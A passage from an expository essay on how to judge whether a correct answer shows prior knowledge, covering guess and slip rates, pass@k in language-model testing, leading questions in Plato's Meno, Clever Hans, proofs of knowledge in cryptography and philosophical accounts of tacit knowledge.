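| it believes the statement, and aiming at truth is the only cause | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
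| it believes the statement, and this helps it to predict related things correctly | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

"Believes" here means the model gives the statement high confidence compared with the alternatives. The survey's wording was simpler than the formal definitions and left out the requirement about everything that follows from a belief. Fierro and colleagues think this omission may have affected the philosophers' answers.

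That requirement reintroduces logical omniscience. To know a statement, a model that believes it must also believe everything it implies and nothing that implies its opposite. In ordinary logic, any statement implies every mathematical truth, so the model would have to believe all of mathematics before it could know the capital of Germany. And because a mathematical falsehood implies everything, a single wrong belief about long division would leave the model knowing nothing. No person would meet this requirement either. Fierro and colleagues test it by asking about a sample of the consequences, which is sensible but amounts to using a weaker definition. Their definition in terms of correct predictions is closer to what such a test can measure, because it covers only relevant consequences and requires only that the model probably believes them.

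They illustrate the definitions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Together, the last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so under the strictest definition the model did not know that they are. Under the predictive definition it did, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always true. The strict verdict seems harsh, since plenty of people who know what a platypus is would answer "no" if asked whether mammals lay eggs, taking the question to be about mammals in general.

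None of the five definitions mentions when the model acquired the knowledge, which is a serious gap for a claim about what a model *already* knew. The gap is clearest in the test for justified belief, which a model can pass either by having its answer traced to training data that states the fact or by giving sound reasoning that leads to it. Llama-3 passed in the second way, by explaining step by step why a platypus counts as a mammal. But that explanation would look the same whether the model had stored the classification or had just worked it out from the animal's features. The definition closest to the storage standard is the one about a knowledge bank, and both groups rejected it. Fierro and colleagues point out that nobody had identified such a component in a language model, and that if the "bank" is just whatever the model says, knowing something is no different from asserting it.

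The survey also asked directly whether language models know anything. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no. Computer scientists divided almost evenly, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, the share saying yes rose to 24% among philosophers and 55% among computer scientists. The first question was about the models of 2024. The second depends much less on how good those models were, but philosophers were still less than half as likely as computer scientists to say yes.

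## Ruling out a lucky guess

By any of these standards, a lucky answer is no evidence of prior knowledge. It is rarely possible to tell from a single answer whether it was lucky, but one can calculate how probable that is using two rates. The guess rate is the chance that someone without the knowledge answers correctly, and the slip rate is the chance that someone with the knowledge answers wrongly. If Kate had panicked a little more and written "1605", that would have been a slip.

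### What a correct answer is worth

Suppose 1,000 people answer a question with four options, and half of them know the answer. With a slip rate of 10%, 450 of the 500 who know it answer correctly. The other 500 pick an option at random, and a quarter of them, 125 people, are also right. That makes 575 correct answers, so the probability that someone who answered correctly knew the answer is 450/575, or about 0.78.

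In general, let P(K) be the probability, before the answer, that the answerer has the knowledge, and let *g* be the guess rate and *s* the slip rate. The same reasoning gives

P(K | correct) = P(K)(1 − *s*) / [P(K)(1 − *s*) + (1 − P(K))*g*]

This formula applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The numerator is the probability that the person knows the answer and doesn't slip. The denominator adds to that the probability that they don't know it and guess right.

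Odds are often easier to work with. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the answerer has the knowledge by (1 − *s*)/*g*, which is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 for the four-option question. Three correct answers multiply the odds by about 47. One correct answer to an open question with a guess rate of 0.01 multiplies them by 90.

| Correct answers, with a slip rate of 0.1 | P(K) was 0.5 | P(K) was 0.1 |
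|---|---|---|
| One four-option question | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Three four-option questions | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| One open question, guess rate 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The last column applies when the knowledge would be surprising. If there was only a one-in-ten chance that the answerer had it, a correct answer to a four-option question is still more likely to be a guess. The formula does not determine P(K), so two people who start from different estimates of it can disagree about the same answer without either making an arithmetic error.

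### Several answers from one guess

Multiplying the odds once for each answer assumes that the answers are independent. Getting one question right must not make someone without the knowledge more likely to get the next one right, and one slip must not make someone with the knowledge more likely to slip again.

A single misconception can produce several correct answers. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The method is wrong, but it also gives correct answers for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A teacher who happened to set those four fractions would count four separate pieces of evidence that the pupil could simplify fractions, when all four answers came from the same false rule.

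A hint can also make guesses depend on each other. If one hunch determines the answers to all three four-option questions, the chance of getting all three right without the knowledge is 0.25, compared with 0.016 for independent guesses. Starting from P(K) = 0.5, three correct answers then raise the probability of knowledge to about 0.74 instead of 0.98. The 0.74 is slightly lower than the probability after one correct answer, because someone with the knowledge had three chances to slip.

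### Estimating the two rates

Some tutoring software applies the formula after every step a student takes. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a tutor that teaches students to write short programs in the language Lisp. The tutor divides the skill into 35 rules and estimates the probability that a student has learned each one. It keeps setting exercises until the probability for every rule in a section reaches 0.95. With the four-option rates above, a starting probability of 0.5 and no learning along the way, a rule would reach that level after three correct answers in a row.

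The method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, also allows for learning. After each answer, the tutor adds a chance that the student picked up the rule during that step. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, write this chance separately from the probability that the student already knew the rule. If the chance of learning is 0.1, one correct answer to the four-option question gives a probability of 0.78 that the student knew the rule before answering and 0.80 that he knows it now.

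Nobody can count guesses and slips directly, since a lucky answer looks like any other correct answer. Corbett and colleagues estimate both rates, along with the starting probability and the chance of learning, by choosing the values that best fit earlier students' sequences of right and wrong answers.

Sometimes very different values fit the same results equally well. Suppose 57.5% of a class gets a question right. Half the class might know the answer, with a guess rate of 0.25 and a slip rate of 0.1, or only 35% might know it, with a guess rate of 0.4 and the same slip rate. Both explanations match the result exactly, but the probability that a correct answer came from knowledge is 0.78 under the first and 0.55 under the second. Sequences of answers contain more information than a single percentage, but the problem can persist. *StanBKT* (2026) presents software that helps by estimating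 how uncertain each value is, whereas most existing programs give only a single best estimate.

The Lisp tutor's own results suggest caution. The tutor kept 25 students working until it rated them as having mastered the rules, yet those who had needed more exercises tended to do worse on the final quiz (a correlation of −0.44). Corbett and Anderson offer several explanations, including that the tutor used the same rates for every student and that some students had learned rules other than the intended ones. In the early exercises, a student could pick out the right item using everyday knowledge of lists, without understanding that a Lisp list can contain other lists. Tutoring systems still use the method, according to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026).

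Examiners more often fix the guess rate by convention. *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix* (2010) sets it to zero for open problems such as (3 + 2) × 2 and to 1/*n* for a question with *n* options. The traditional "correction for guessing" in multiple-choice tests uses the second convention and assumes that nobody who knows an answer gets it wrong. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the formula as *R* − *W*/(*C* − 1), for *R* right answers, *W* wrong answers and *C* options per question. An examinee with 25 right and 12 wrong on a five-option test scores 25 − 12/4 = 22, because a blind guesser gets, on average, one right for every four wrong. Each of the 25 right answers therefore has an 88% chance of being one the examinee knew. But the correction is accurate only on average, so an examinee who guesses unusually well still gets too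 high a score.

### Informed guesses

Most guesses draw on some knowledge. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that examinees either know the answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". In Frary's example, an examinee cannot answer any of 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option in each. This raises his chance of guessing each answer correctly from 1/4 to 1/3, so he can expect 5 right and 10 wrong. His expected score is 5 − 10/3 = 1⅔ points, even after the correction for guessing.

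An examiner can work out the blind guess rate from the question paper, but the informed guess rate depends on what else the answerer knows, which is usually part of what the examiner is trying to find out. Socrates' last question to the boy is an extreme case. A stranger pointing at random at one of the three kinds of line would have been right about a third of the time, but if the boy remembered that the other two had failed, his chance of guessing correctly was close to 1.

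A correct answer to an open question is less likely to be a lucky guess, though general knowledge still narrows the possible answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which tests language models on facts they cannot infer, uses founding years as an example. Someone who knows nothing specific about an institution might still place its founding between 1500 and 2025. That leaves about 500 years to choose from, so giving the exact year takes about 9 bits of stored information, where each bit settles one yes-or-no question and nine bits can single out one possibility among 512.

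A blind guess within that span has a 0.2% chance of being right. Suppose the institution is a football club, and the answerer knows roughly when such clubs were founded. If this narrows the span to 40 years, the chance of a correct guess rises to 2.5%, and the year itself accounts for only a little over 5 bits of information. A correct year is still good evidence, but a correct decade would be weak evidence, because one guess in four would be right.

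### One right answer in a hundred tries

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models guess when they are uncertain because training and most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A tester can also ask a model the same question hundreds of times, which would be hard with a person. A common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. For a model that only guesses, and is right with probability *g* each time, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *g*)^*k*. If *g* is 0.01, at least one of 100 answers will be correct about 63% of the time.

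So a report that a model "can solve" a problem is weak evidence of knowledge if it means only that the model succeeded at least once in a hundred tries. Even if a model with the knowledge were certain to succeed at least once, the report would raise the probability of knowledge only from 0.5 to 0.61. But if the full record is one success and ninety-nine failures, it is strong evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, at least by the readiness standard, because a model with the knowledge and a slip rate of 0.1 should be right about ninety times.

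*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of lucky guesses with a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, got every problem right at least once in 8,192 tries per problem. Picking at random among the 30 values would have had about a 97% chance of solving any given problem within the first hundred tries.

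*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping *k* between 2 and 32, so that flawed reasoning is less likely to reach the right answer by chance. That helps, but no fixed limit is safe for every test. If a question has 30 equally likely answers, 32 random guesses will include the right one about two times in three. The tester has to calculate the chance baseline for each question and compare the model's score with it.

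### Guarding against luck

The simplest safeguard is to count how often the answer is right. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, guessing would produce five or more correct answers in a hundred only about 0.3% of the time. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. On one set of integration problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got at least 20% of samples right on 56% of the problems, and at least 80% right on 40%. On a harder collection, the figures were 15% and 1%. The model was unreliable on the harder set, but its successes there weren't necessarily luck, since being right one time in five is far above chance when there are thousands of plausible answers.

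Repeating a question can also fail to expose a lucky guess. If a model always makes the same guess and it happens to be right, a hundred correct answers are no better evidence of knowledge than one. Rewording the question helps if the guess depends on the wording, but it is better to ask about other facts that a knowledgeable answerer should also know. Agreement between models may add little, because the models may be related, and Li treats shared wrong answers about rare facts as a sign of this.

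Asking more questions also helps, but it can take hundreds. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods*, calculate how many five-option questions it takes to decide whether an examinee can answer at least half from knowledge. A 95% chance of deciding correctly takes 17 questions for someone who can answer a quarter from knowledge, and 402 for someone who can answer 45%. The calculation assumes independent answers and blind guesses. Extra questions would not remove the advantage of an examinee who can regularly rule out an option or two.

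Blind guesses are rarely correct when a question has many possible answers, so asking for an exact year or a six-digit number is better than offering four choices. To measure informed guessing, a tester can put the same questions to answerers known to lack the content, such as students about to start the course being examined or language models whose training ended before the event in question. Their success rate estimates *g* directly, including the contribution of general knowledge. But they need about as much general knowledge as the answerer under test, and an older model often has less, which would make the estimate too low.

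### Right answers from faulty reasoning

The pupil who crossed out the sixes was following a method, so he was not guessing in the ordinary sense. Whether his success counts as luck depends on what K stands for. If K stands for the ability to simplify fractions, his false rule is one way to answer correctly without that ability, and the guess rate has to include it.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls a correct final answer reached through flawed reasoning a "false positive". *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts examples of these from a small language model into types. In one, the model finds *x* = −5 when the correct value is 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value of *x*, so the error doesn't affect the answer. In another, it infers a general rule from a few cases without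 proving it, and the rule happens to be true. The "miracle steps" of the title occur when a solution goes through confused working and then states the correct value without justification, as with *x* = 1003 in one example.

Some of these errors count against the model more than others. A solver who loses a minus sign may still understand the method. An unexplained 1003 suggests that the answer came from something other than the written reasoning, possibly luck or memory.

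The obvious way to rule out a lucky guess is to read the reasoning, but this is slow, so researchers have other language models do it. A measure called CoT-Pass@k (CoT stands for "chain of thought") requires a sample to have both a correct answer and reasoning that a judging model accepts. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested the measure by planting errors separately in the reasoning and in the final answers. With two of the judging models, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, the score collapsed when the final answer was wrong, and the paper concludes that the measure often depends more on the answer than on the reasoning. In one experiment, CoT-Pass@64 was identical to ordinary pass@64 at every length limit tested. That result alone could mean that every solved problem had at least one sound solution among its 64 samples. The planted errors are better evidence because the researchers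 knew which steps were wrong.

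## Ruling out that the questioner supplied the answer

Even when luck is unlikely, the answer may have come from the person asking. Suppose a teacher asks, "Did Elizabeth I die in 1603?" and the pupil says yes. If the teacher would only have asked about the true date, the pupil could have got it right without knowing any history. If she had read out ten dates in random order and in the same voice, and he had said yes only to 1603, his answer would be much better evidence that he already knew the date.

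Questions can reveal the answer whenever the answer affects their choice, order or tone. One way to check is to consider whether the questioner would have behaved differently if the correct answer had been different.

An examiner can help a pupil reach the right answer without saying anything about the subject if she asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers. Suppose a pupil who knows nothing picks one of four options at random and switches to another at random when she asks this. His chance of ending on the right option is 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2, twice the rate of blind guessing. If she repeats the question until he is right, and he never returns to an option he has dropped, he always ends with the correct answer. People do the same with a language model when they tell it to check only its wrong answers.

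### What Socrates asks for

The boy replies 52 times in Benjamin Jowett's translation of the geometry lesson, in Plato's *Extract from Meno Dialogue*. The questions require very different amounts of thought. In most of them, Socrates makes a statement and asks whether the boy agrees. In some he asks for a number, and in only four he asks the boy to say which line will give the double square.

| Socrates asks the boy to | Before the diagonal appears | From then on |
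|---|---|---|
| agree with a statement | 32 | 5 |
| give a number | 6 | 5 |
| say which line gives the double square | 3 | 1 |

The diagonal first appears in the forty-second question, when Socrates asks whether "this line, reaching from corner to corner" cuts each of the small squares in half. The boy fails three times to find the line before that question and succeeds only after it. If the correct answer had been some other line, Socrates would have drawn that one.

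The boy also agrees with all 37 statements Socrates puts to him. Two of them are false: that four lines of double length enclose eight square feet, and that the figure Socrates then draws is the eight-foot square. Both follow from the boy's own mistake, so he has a reason to accept them. But he is enslaved and his owner is watching, so he also has reason to agree with whatever he hears, and his replies fit that explanation just as well.

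One exchange suggests that the boy was not simply following Socrates' tone. After the boy's first wrong answer, Socrates reminds him that the figure must have equal sides and asks whether he still says that doubling the side of a square doubles its area. Many pupils would take this as a warning and change their answer, but the boy sticks to his.

Socrates could have tested whether the boy was merely agreeing with him by suggesting something false that did not follow from anything the boy had said. He might have asked, in the same tone, whether the corner-to-corner line cut off a third of each square. A "no" would have shown that the boy was looking at the drawing and judging for himself.

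### Did Socrates teach him?

In *On the Teaching of Virtue in Plato's Meno*, Stone (2010) says that Socrates teaches the boy a truth by asking leading questions, as mathematics teachers still do. Stone also says that Socrates brings in a new answer of his own when he introduces the diagonal. Stone does not think this spoils the demonstration, because he takes its official conclusion to be that teaching and reminding are the same thing. Roslyn Weiss, whom Stone cites, calls the demonstration a "farce". If Stone is right, the lesson may be a good account of how people learn mathematics, but it cannot help anyone distinguish eliciting knowledge from teaching it.

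The usual reply is that the boy had to see for himself why each step holds. Vlastos (1965), in *Anamnesis in the Meno*, criticises an earlier scholar for treating the suggestions in Socrates' questions as if they had the same logical status as what the boy learns from his senses. He also argues that the correction of the two mistakes is, for practical purposes, a proof that a side of three or four feet is inconsistent with the rule that a square with side *x* has area *x*². Dimas, in *True Belief in the Meno*, similarly argues that the boy has sufficient reason for asserting his belief, even though he does not yet have knowledge.

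This reply is strongest for the boy's mistakes. He says that three threes are nine and that twice four is eight, so he can see without taking Socrates' word for it that a three-foot side is wrong. The reply is weaker for the diagonal, because the boy just says "yes" to the claim that the line halves each square, and Socrates doesn't ask him why. Even if the boy understood every step, he would only have followed a proof that Socrates had already found.

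Marshall (2019), in *Socrates' defensible devices in Plato's Meno*, accepts that Socrates often gives people ready-made arguments and that this can deprive them of the chance to think for themselves. He defends the practice as teaching, because a ready-made argument can be a starting point that the learner later has to defend against objections. But it may still be a poor way to test what the learner already knew. Marshall describes a friend in his sixties who prints documents by following written instructions. This works until the printer defaults to double-sided printing, which the instructions don't cover, and he doesn't know what to do. Before then, nobody could have told from the printed pages that he didn't know how to use the printer.

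### Repeating the lesson with living people

*From ancient Greece to modern education* (Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of what people take away from Plato's dialogue. An experimenter asked 58 Argentines, 37 adults and 21 adolescents aged 12 to 18, a script of 50 questions aloud, closely based on Plato's. If a participant gave a correct answer where the boy had made a mistake, the experimenter skipped the questions that dealt with that mistake. *¿Qué podemos aprender hoy de experimentar con el diálogo socrático* (Pezzatti, Battro and colleagues) describes the study in detail in Spanish.

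Every participant gave the boy's answer on 28 of the 50 questions, and average agreement was 93.7%. Many of the questions only ask for a "yes" to something obvious, so the shared mistakes are more interesting than the overall agreement. When the experimenter first asked for the side of the double square, 55% of the participants doubled the original side, as the boy had, while 41% answered correctly and 3% made some other mistake. Of the 26 people who reached the question to which the boy answered "three feet", 12 gave the same answer. Most of the others noticed that three times three is nine and tried two and a half.

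After the dialogue, which took about 15 minutes, the experimenter showed each participant a square of a different size and asked them to double its area. Twelve of the 21 adolescents and 12 of the 37 adults failed, or 41% of all participants, although the 2011 abstract says "almost 50%".

Participants who answered more of the questions were less likely to solve the new problem, but this does not mean that the questions did harm. Those who made the boy's mistakes answered more questions, while those who already knew some geometry skipped ahead and would probably have done better anyway. For the same reason, the dialogue cannot be credited with all 34 successes. Twenty-four people gave the right answer the first time the experimenter asked. If all of them also solved the new problem, only 10 of the other 34 participants did.

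A later experiment dealt with this by adding a control group. Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman, in *Producing or reproducing reasoning?* (2017), tested 81 teenagers at two science camps in Patagonia. At one camp, chosen at random, 41 teenagers attended a 40-minute lecture based on the dialogue and answered its 23 questions in writing. The 40 at the other camp did a quiet activity instead. All the taught teenagers answered wrongly the first two times the lecturer asked about the double square, so they did not arrive with the answer ready to give.

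Nine of the taught teenagers could not answer the lecture's last question, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The other 32, or 78% of the class, answered it and would have passed if the test had ended there, as Socrates's questioning did. Everyone then received a booklet of nine problems, with three minutes for each. The first was to draw a square with double the area of a two-by-two square, the problem the lecture had just solved. Among the taught teenagers in the analysis, 57% succeeded, compared with none of the control group. If the nine who were left out are counted as failures, the success rate falls to about 44%.

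The first problem used a square of the same size, so a teenager could have solved it by copying the lecture's drawing from memory. The other eight problems were a better test of what the teenagers who solved it had learned. Four of the eight could be solved with the diagonal, including one about doubling a swimming pool without cutting down the trees at its corners, and the rest did not need it.

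| Group | Correct on problems that use the diagonal | Correct on the others |
|---|---|---|
| No lecture | 11% | 53% |
| Lecture, but did not double the square | 17% | 56% |
| Lecture, and doubled the square | 63% | 69% |

The teenagers who doubled the square did much better on the other diagonal problems. On problems that did not use the diagonal, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, so general ability at geometry is unlikely to explain the whole result. The teenagers who had followed the lecture but could not double the square did about as well as those who had never heard it.

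At the end of the dialogue, people in all these positions give the same correct answer. The later problems distinguish them because no questions lead up to the solution, so anyone who solves one must use what they now know. A transfer test of this kind cannot show whether they knew it before the lesson. The control group's failure shows that the teenagers needed the lesson, or something like it, but a believer in recollection could say that they only needed someone to ask the right questions.

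A drawing can also give away an answer. Among the problems that did not need the diagonal, the lecture improved performance on only one, drawing a square with four times the area. Goldin and colleagues point out that the lecturer had drawn that square twice during the lesson.

### A questioner who does not know the answer

Battro (2012), in *Neurosciences and the human person*, describes plans for software that would put Socrates' questions to students on laptops. This would remove any hints in the questioner's voice or face, but somebody would still have chosen and ordered the questions to lead to the diagonal.

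The standard remedy is to use a questioner who does not know the answer. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin whose owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, spent years teaching him arithmetic and reading. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. He could also answer strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a trick, and in September 1904 a commission of experts found no sign of one. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans that autumn and published the results in a 1907 book.

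In one of Pfungst's tests, von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Hans had to tap the sum, which neither man knew. They then repeated each problem after telling each other the numbers. Hans was right in 3 of 31 trials when neither man knew the sum and in 29 of 31 when both did. Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinkers. Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

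Pfungst found the signal. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads moved up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst could make Hans tap any number by moving his own head at the right moment. In the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's part and tapped with his hand while 25 people each concentrated on a number. All but two made the same movements without knowing it. Von Osten was honest, but he still cued Hans because he could not suppress a signal he did not know he was giving.

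A similar question arose about facilitated communication, in which a facilitator supports the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak while that person types. The method spread quickly in the United States in the early 1990s, after people doctors had considered profoundly disabled appeared to type fluent sentences. Some of the messages accused relatives of abuse, so it mattered a great deal who was writing them.

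In *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) asked 12 people with autism, working with nine facilitators, to type the names of everyday objects shown in pictures. In some trials, the participant and the facilitator each saw a picture the other could not, and neither knew whether the pictures were the same. The participants typed the correct name only when both had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, they sometimes typed the name of the facilitator's picture.

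Supporters of the method objected that the participants were anxious about being tested or had trouble finding words. Either problem could explain why someone types nothing or the wrong word, but not how they could type the name of a picture that only the facilitator had seen. Giving the questioner false information is therefore more useful than giving them none. An answerer may fail with an ignorant questioner for several reasons, but a wrong answer that matches the questioner's false belief shows that the questioner supplied it. A tester can do the same with a language model by putting a false hint in the prompt and seeing whether the model repeats it.

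We learn much less from the experiment about the participants than about the typed words. A participant might have recognised a picture of a key but had no way to say so. If the questioner supplied an answer, that answer is evidence of neither knowledge nor ignorance.

### Proofs of knowledge

Cryptographers have the strictest definition of what it takes to extract knowledge from an answerer. They need one because a machine that logs in to a server must prove it knows a secret key, preferably without revealing it. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, first presented in 1985. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) gave the definition that became standard.

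Roughly, a machine knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called an extractor, can extract the secret by questioning the machine. The extractor may also rewind the machine to an earlier state and ask something else. The same extractor must work whatever the secret is, so nobody can build a particular answer into its questions. Socrates would not qualify as an extractor, because he chose his questions for one theorem that he already knew.

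A protocol that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 shows how extraction works. It uses remainders. Everyone knows the numbers *p* = 23, *q* = 11 and *g* = 2. The machine's secret is *x* = 7, and its public key is the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23, which is *y* = 13. To prove that it knows *x*, the machine goes through these steps with a questioner:

1. The machine picks a random number *r*, here 3, and keeps it hidden. It sends *t* = 2³ = 8, which commits it to that choice.
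2. The questioner sends a random challenge *c* from 0 to 10.
3. The machine replies with *s*, the remainder when *r* + *cx* is divided by 11.
4. The questioner checks that 2^*s* and *t* × *y*^*c* leave the same remainder when divided by 23.

The numbers agree for an honest machine because 2^(*r* + *cx*) = 2^*r* × (2^*x*)^*c*, and the remainders of powers of 2 on division by 23 repeat every 11 steps. A single reply does not reveal *x*, since the hidden *r* could have been any number from 0 to 10.

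The extractor asks for a second reply. It sends the challenge 2 and receives 6, because 3 + 14 = 17, which leaves 6. It then rewinds the machine to the moment after it sent 8, so that *r* is still 3, and sends the challenge 5. This time it receives 5, because 3 + 35 = 38, which leaves 5. Both replies pass the check: the two sides leave 18 for the first challenge and 9 for the second. Subtracting one reply from the other removes *r* and leaves an equation for the secret:

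*x* = (6 − 5)/(2 − 5) = 1/(−3) mod 11

Here "mod 11" means that only remainders after division by 11 matter, so −3 is the same as 8. Since 8 × 7 = 56 leaves a remainder of 1, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 7, and the secret is therefore 7.

This also limits how often a machine can pass by luck. Anything that could answer two different challenges after sending the same *t* would reveal *x*, so if nobody can get *x* from a machine, it can be ready for at most one challenge per *t*. It can prepare for that challenge by working backwards from a reply. For the challenge 2, it can choose the reply 4 and send *t* = 2, which will pass because 2⁴ = 16 and 2 × 13² = 338 both leave a remainder of 16. With 11 possible challenges, it has a 1/11 chance of guessing the right one, and a 1/1,331 chance of passing three independent rounds.

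The machine must commit to *t* before it receives the challenge. If it received the challenge first, it could use it to choose a *t* that let it pass every time without the secret. A transcript of a successful exchange therefore proves nothing to someone who was not there, since the two sides could have agreed on the challenges beforehand. A reader of the *Meno* is in much the same position, with only the written dialogue to go on.

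Bellare and Goldreich's definition allows for machines that pass only some of the time. If a machine passes with probability *p*, and κ is the probability of passing attributed to luck, the extractor's average running time may be at most a modest amount of work divided by *p* − κ. (Here *p* is a probability, not the 23 above, and κ is 1/11 in the example.) The extractor may therefore take a long time to get the secret from a machine that barely beats the guess rate, but it should get it quickly from one that always passes.

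The definition must limit the extractor's time. Otherwise, an extractor could ignore the machine and try every possible value of *x* until one gave the public key, and any object would count as knowing the secret. The small example has only 11 values to try, so it shows how extraction works, but a successful extraction from it would prove nothing about the machine. In real use, *q* typically has about 77 digits, and the best known methods for ordinary computers would need something like 10³⁸ steps. An extractor that gets the secret from two replies and a division must therefore have got it from the machine. Nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible, so even this definition relies on an assumption about which problems are hard. Similar doubts arise about probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal states, because a probe may learn to do the task itself.

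The definition leaves out much of what people usually mean by knowledge. How the machine got the secret doesn't matter, so a stolen key counts as much as one it generated itself. The machine needs no justification or understanding, so a chip that multiplies and adds will meet the definition. The extractor must also be able to recognise a correct answer, which is easy for a key but may be impossible for a definition of virtue.

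It also applies only to answerers that somebody can rewind. A tester who runs a language model on her own computer can restore the same text and ask a different next question. She cannot do this with a person, or with a chatbot whose memory she cannot reset. Socrates' plan to ask the boy the same questions many times and in different forms is about as close as one can get with people, but the boy would remember the earlier rounds, and each one might teach him something.

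## Telling recall from working out in people

When neither luck nor the questions explain a correct answer, the person either recalled it or worked it out. The clearest account of how to tell which comes from a dispute among philosophers about how people understand sentences.

### A language with a hundred sentences

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with only ten names and ten predicates (words such as "bald" that describe someone). Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", *Fa* is true when John is bald.

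One speaker might have memorised the 100 meanings separately, while another might know the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, points out that a theory of the language needs 100 basic statements, or axioms, if it lists the sentences, and 21 if it gives the words and the rule. Both speakers will give the same answer when asked what *Fa* means. The first recalls it, while the second recalls what two words mean and works out the meaning of the sentence.

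Evans thought we could tell the two kinds of speaker apart by how they learn. Ten well-chosen sentences can include every name and every predicate once. A learner who can pick out the parts could then understand the other ninety without being taught them, but someone learning the sentences as a list would need each one explained.

People who memorized a list of sentences also forget differently from people who learned the parts. Suppose that after an illness a speaker no longer understands ten of the sentences, all about John. If she knew the language by its parts, forgetting one name would explain the loss. If she had memorized a list and lost ten sentences at random, the chance that all ten would share a word is about one in 870 billion.

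Evans took these patterns as evidence about causes. In someone who knows the parts, a single underlying state helps to explain why she understands all ten sentences about John, and two such states together explain her understanding of any one sentence. Someone who has only a list has a hundred separate states, one for each sentence.

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

A decade earlier, the American philosopher W. V. Quine had asked what evidence could show that a speaker was using one set of rules rather than another. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), he imagines two English grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. One follows the old Latin grammarians, and the other is a streamlined system by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they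 all end up sounding alike.

In Quine's terms, both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys, but each *guides* only half of them. A rule fits behaviour that it describes correctly, but guides it only if the person knows the rule and can state it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives a similar example of a cyclist who takes a corner without falling. Complicated equations describe her movements, but she doesn't have to know them to keep her balance.

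Quine questioned Noam Chomsky's view that native speakers have a particular grammar unconsciously in mind, even when a different one would allow the same sentences. He did not claim that this was impossible, but asked what would count as evidence for it, since speakers' judgements about which sentences are acceptable will fit both grammars.

Asking the speakers doesn't help much either. One grammar might divide a sentence *ABC* into *AB* and *C*, and the other into *A* and *BC*. If a linguist asks native speakers which division is the real one, he is asking a question he does not yet understand himself. Quine suggested looking at which inferences and rewordings speakers accept.

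According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Nagel argued that speakers often recognise an accurate statement of a grammatical rule as something they already knew, much as a patient in psychoanalysis may come to acknowledge a hidden motive. Stephen Stich replied that most of the rules linguists propose are too technical for speakers to recognise in this way. A feeling of recognition would be weak evidence of prior knowledge anyway, since people can have it about things that are new to them, as Aristotle noticed.

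### When a list behaves like a rule

A version of Quine's problem also arises for Evans's language. A third speaker might have no general rule for combining words but have learned separately how each predicate combines with a name. Like a speaker with the general rule, she would understand new combinations and would lose all the sentences about John together.

Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account, proposed looking at how speakers revise what they know. Suppose both speakers have misunderstood how the language works, and *Fa* really means that John *used to be* bald. One correction changes all 100 sentences for a speaker with a general rule, but correcting *F* changes only ten for a speaker who learned the rule separately for each predicate.

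Davies also described a case in which the pattern of forgetting is misleading. A speaker has memorised all 100 meanings separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Each cell needs two nutrients, one supplied along its row and the other along its column. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker forgets the meanings of all ten sentences with a particular name at once, despite never having stored the name as a separate item. The calculation that gave one chance in 870 billion doesn't apply, because it assumed that the losses were independent.

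Davies's explanation is that the nutrient supply is not sensitive to the information in the cells. The two speakers also differ in how they revise what they know. If both learn from a single sentence that *a* names Harry and not John, the one who knows the parts will understand all ten *a*-sentences differently, while the one with the grid will change only one cell. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies Davies's account to language models.

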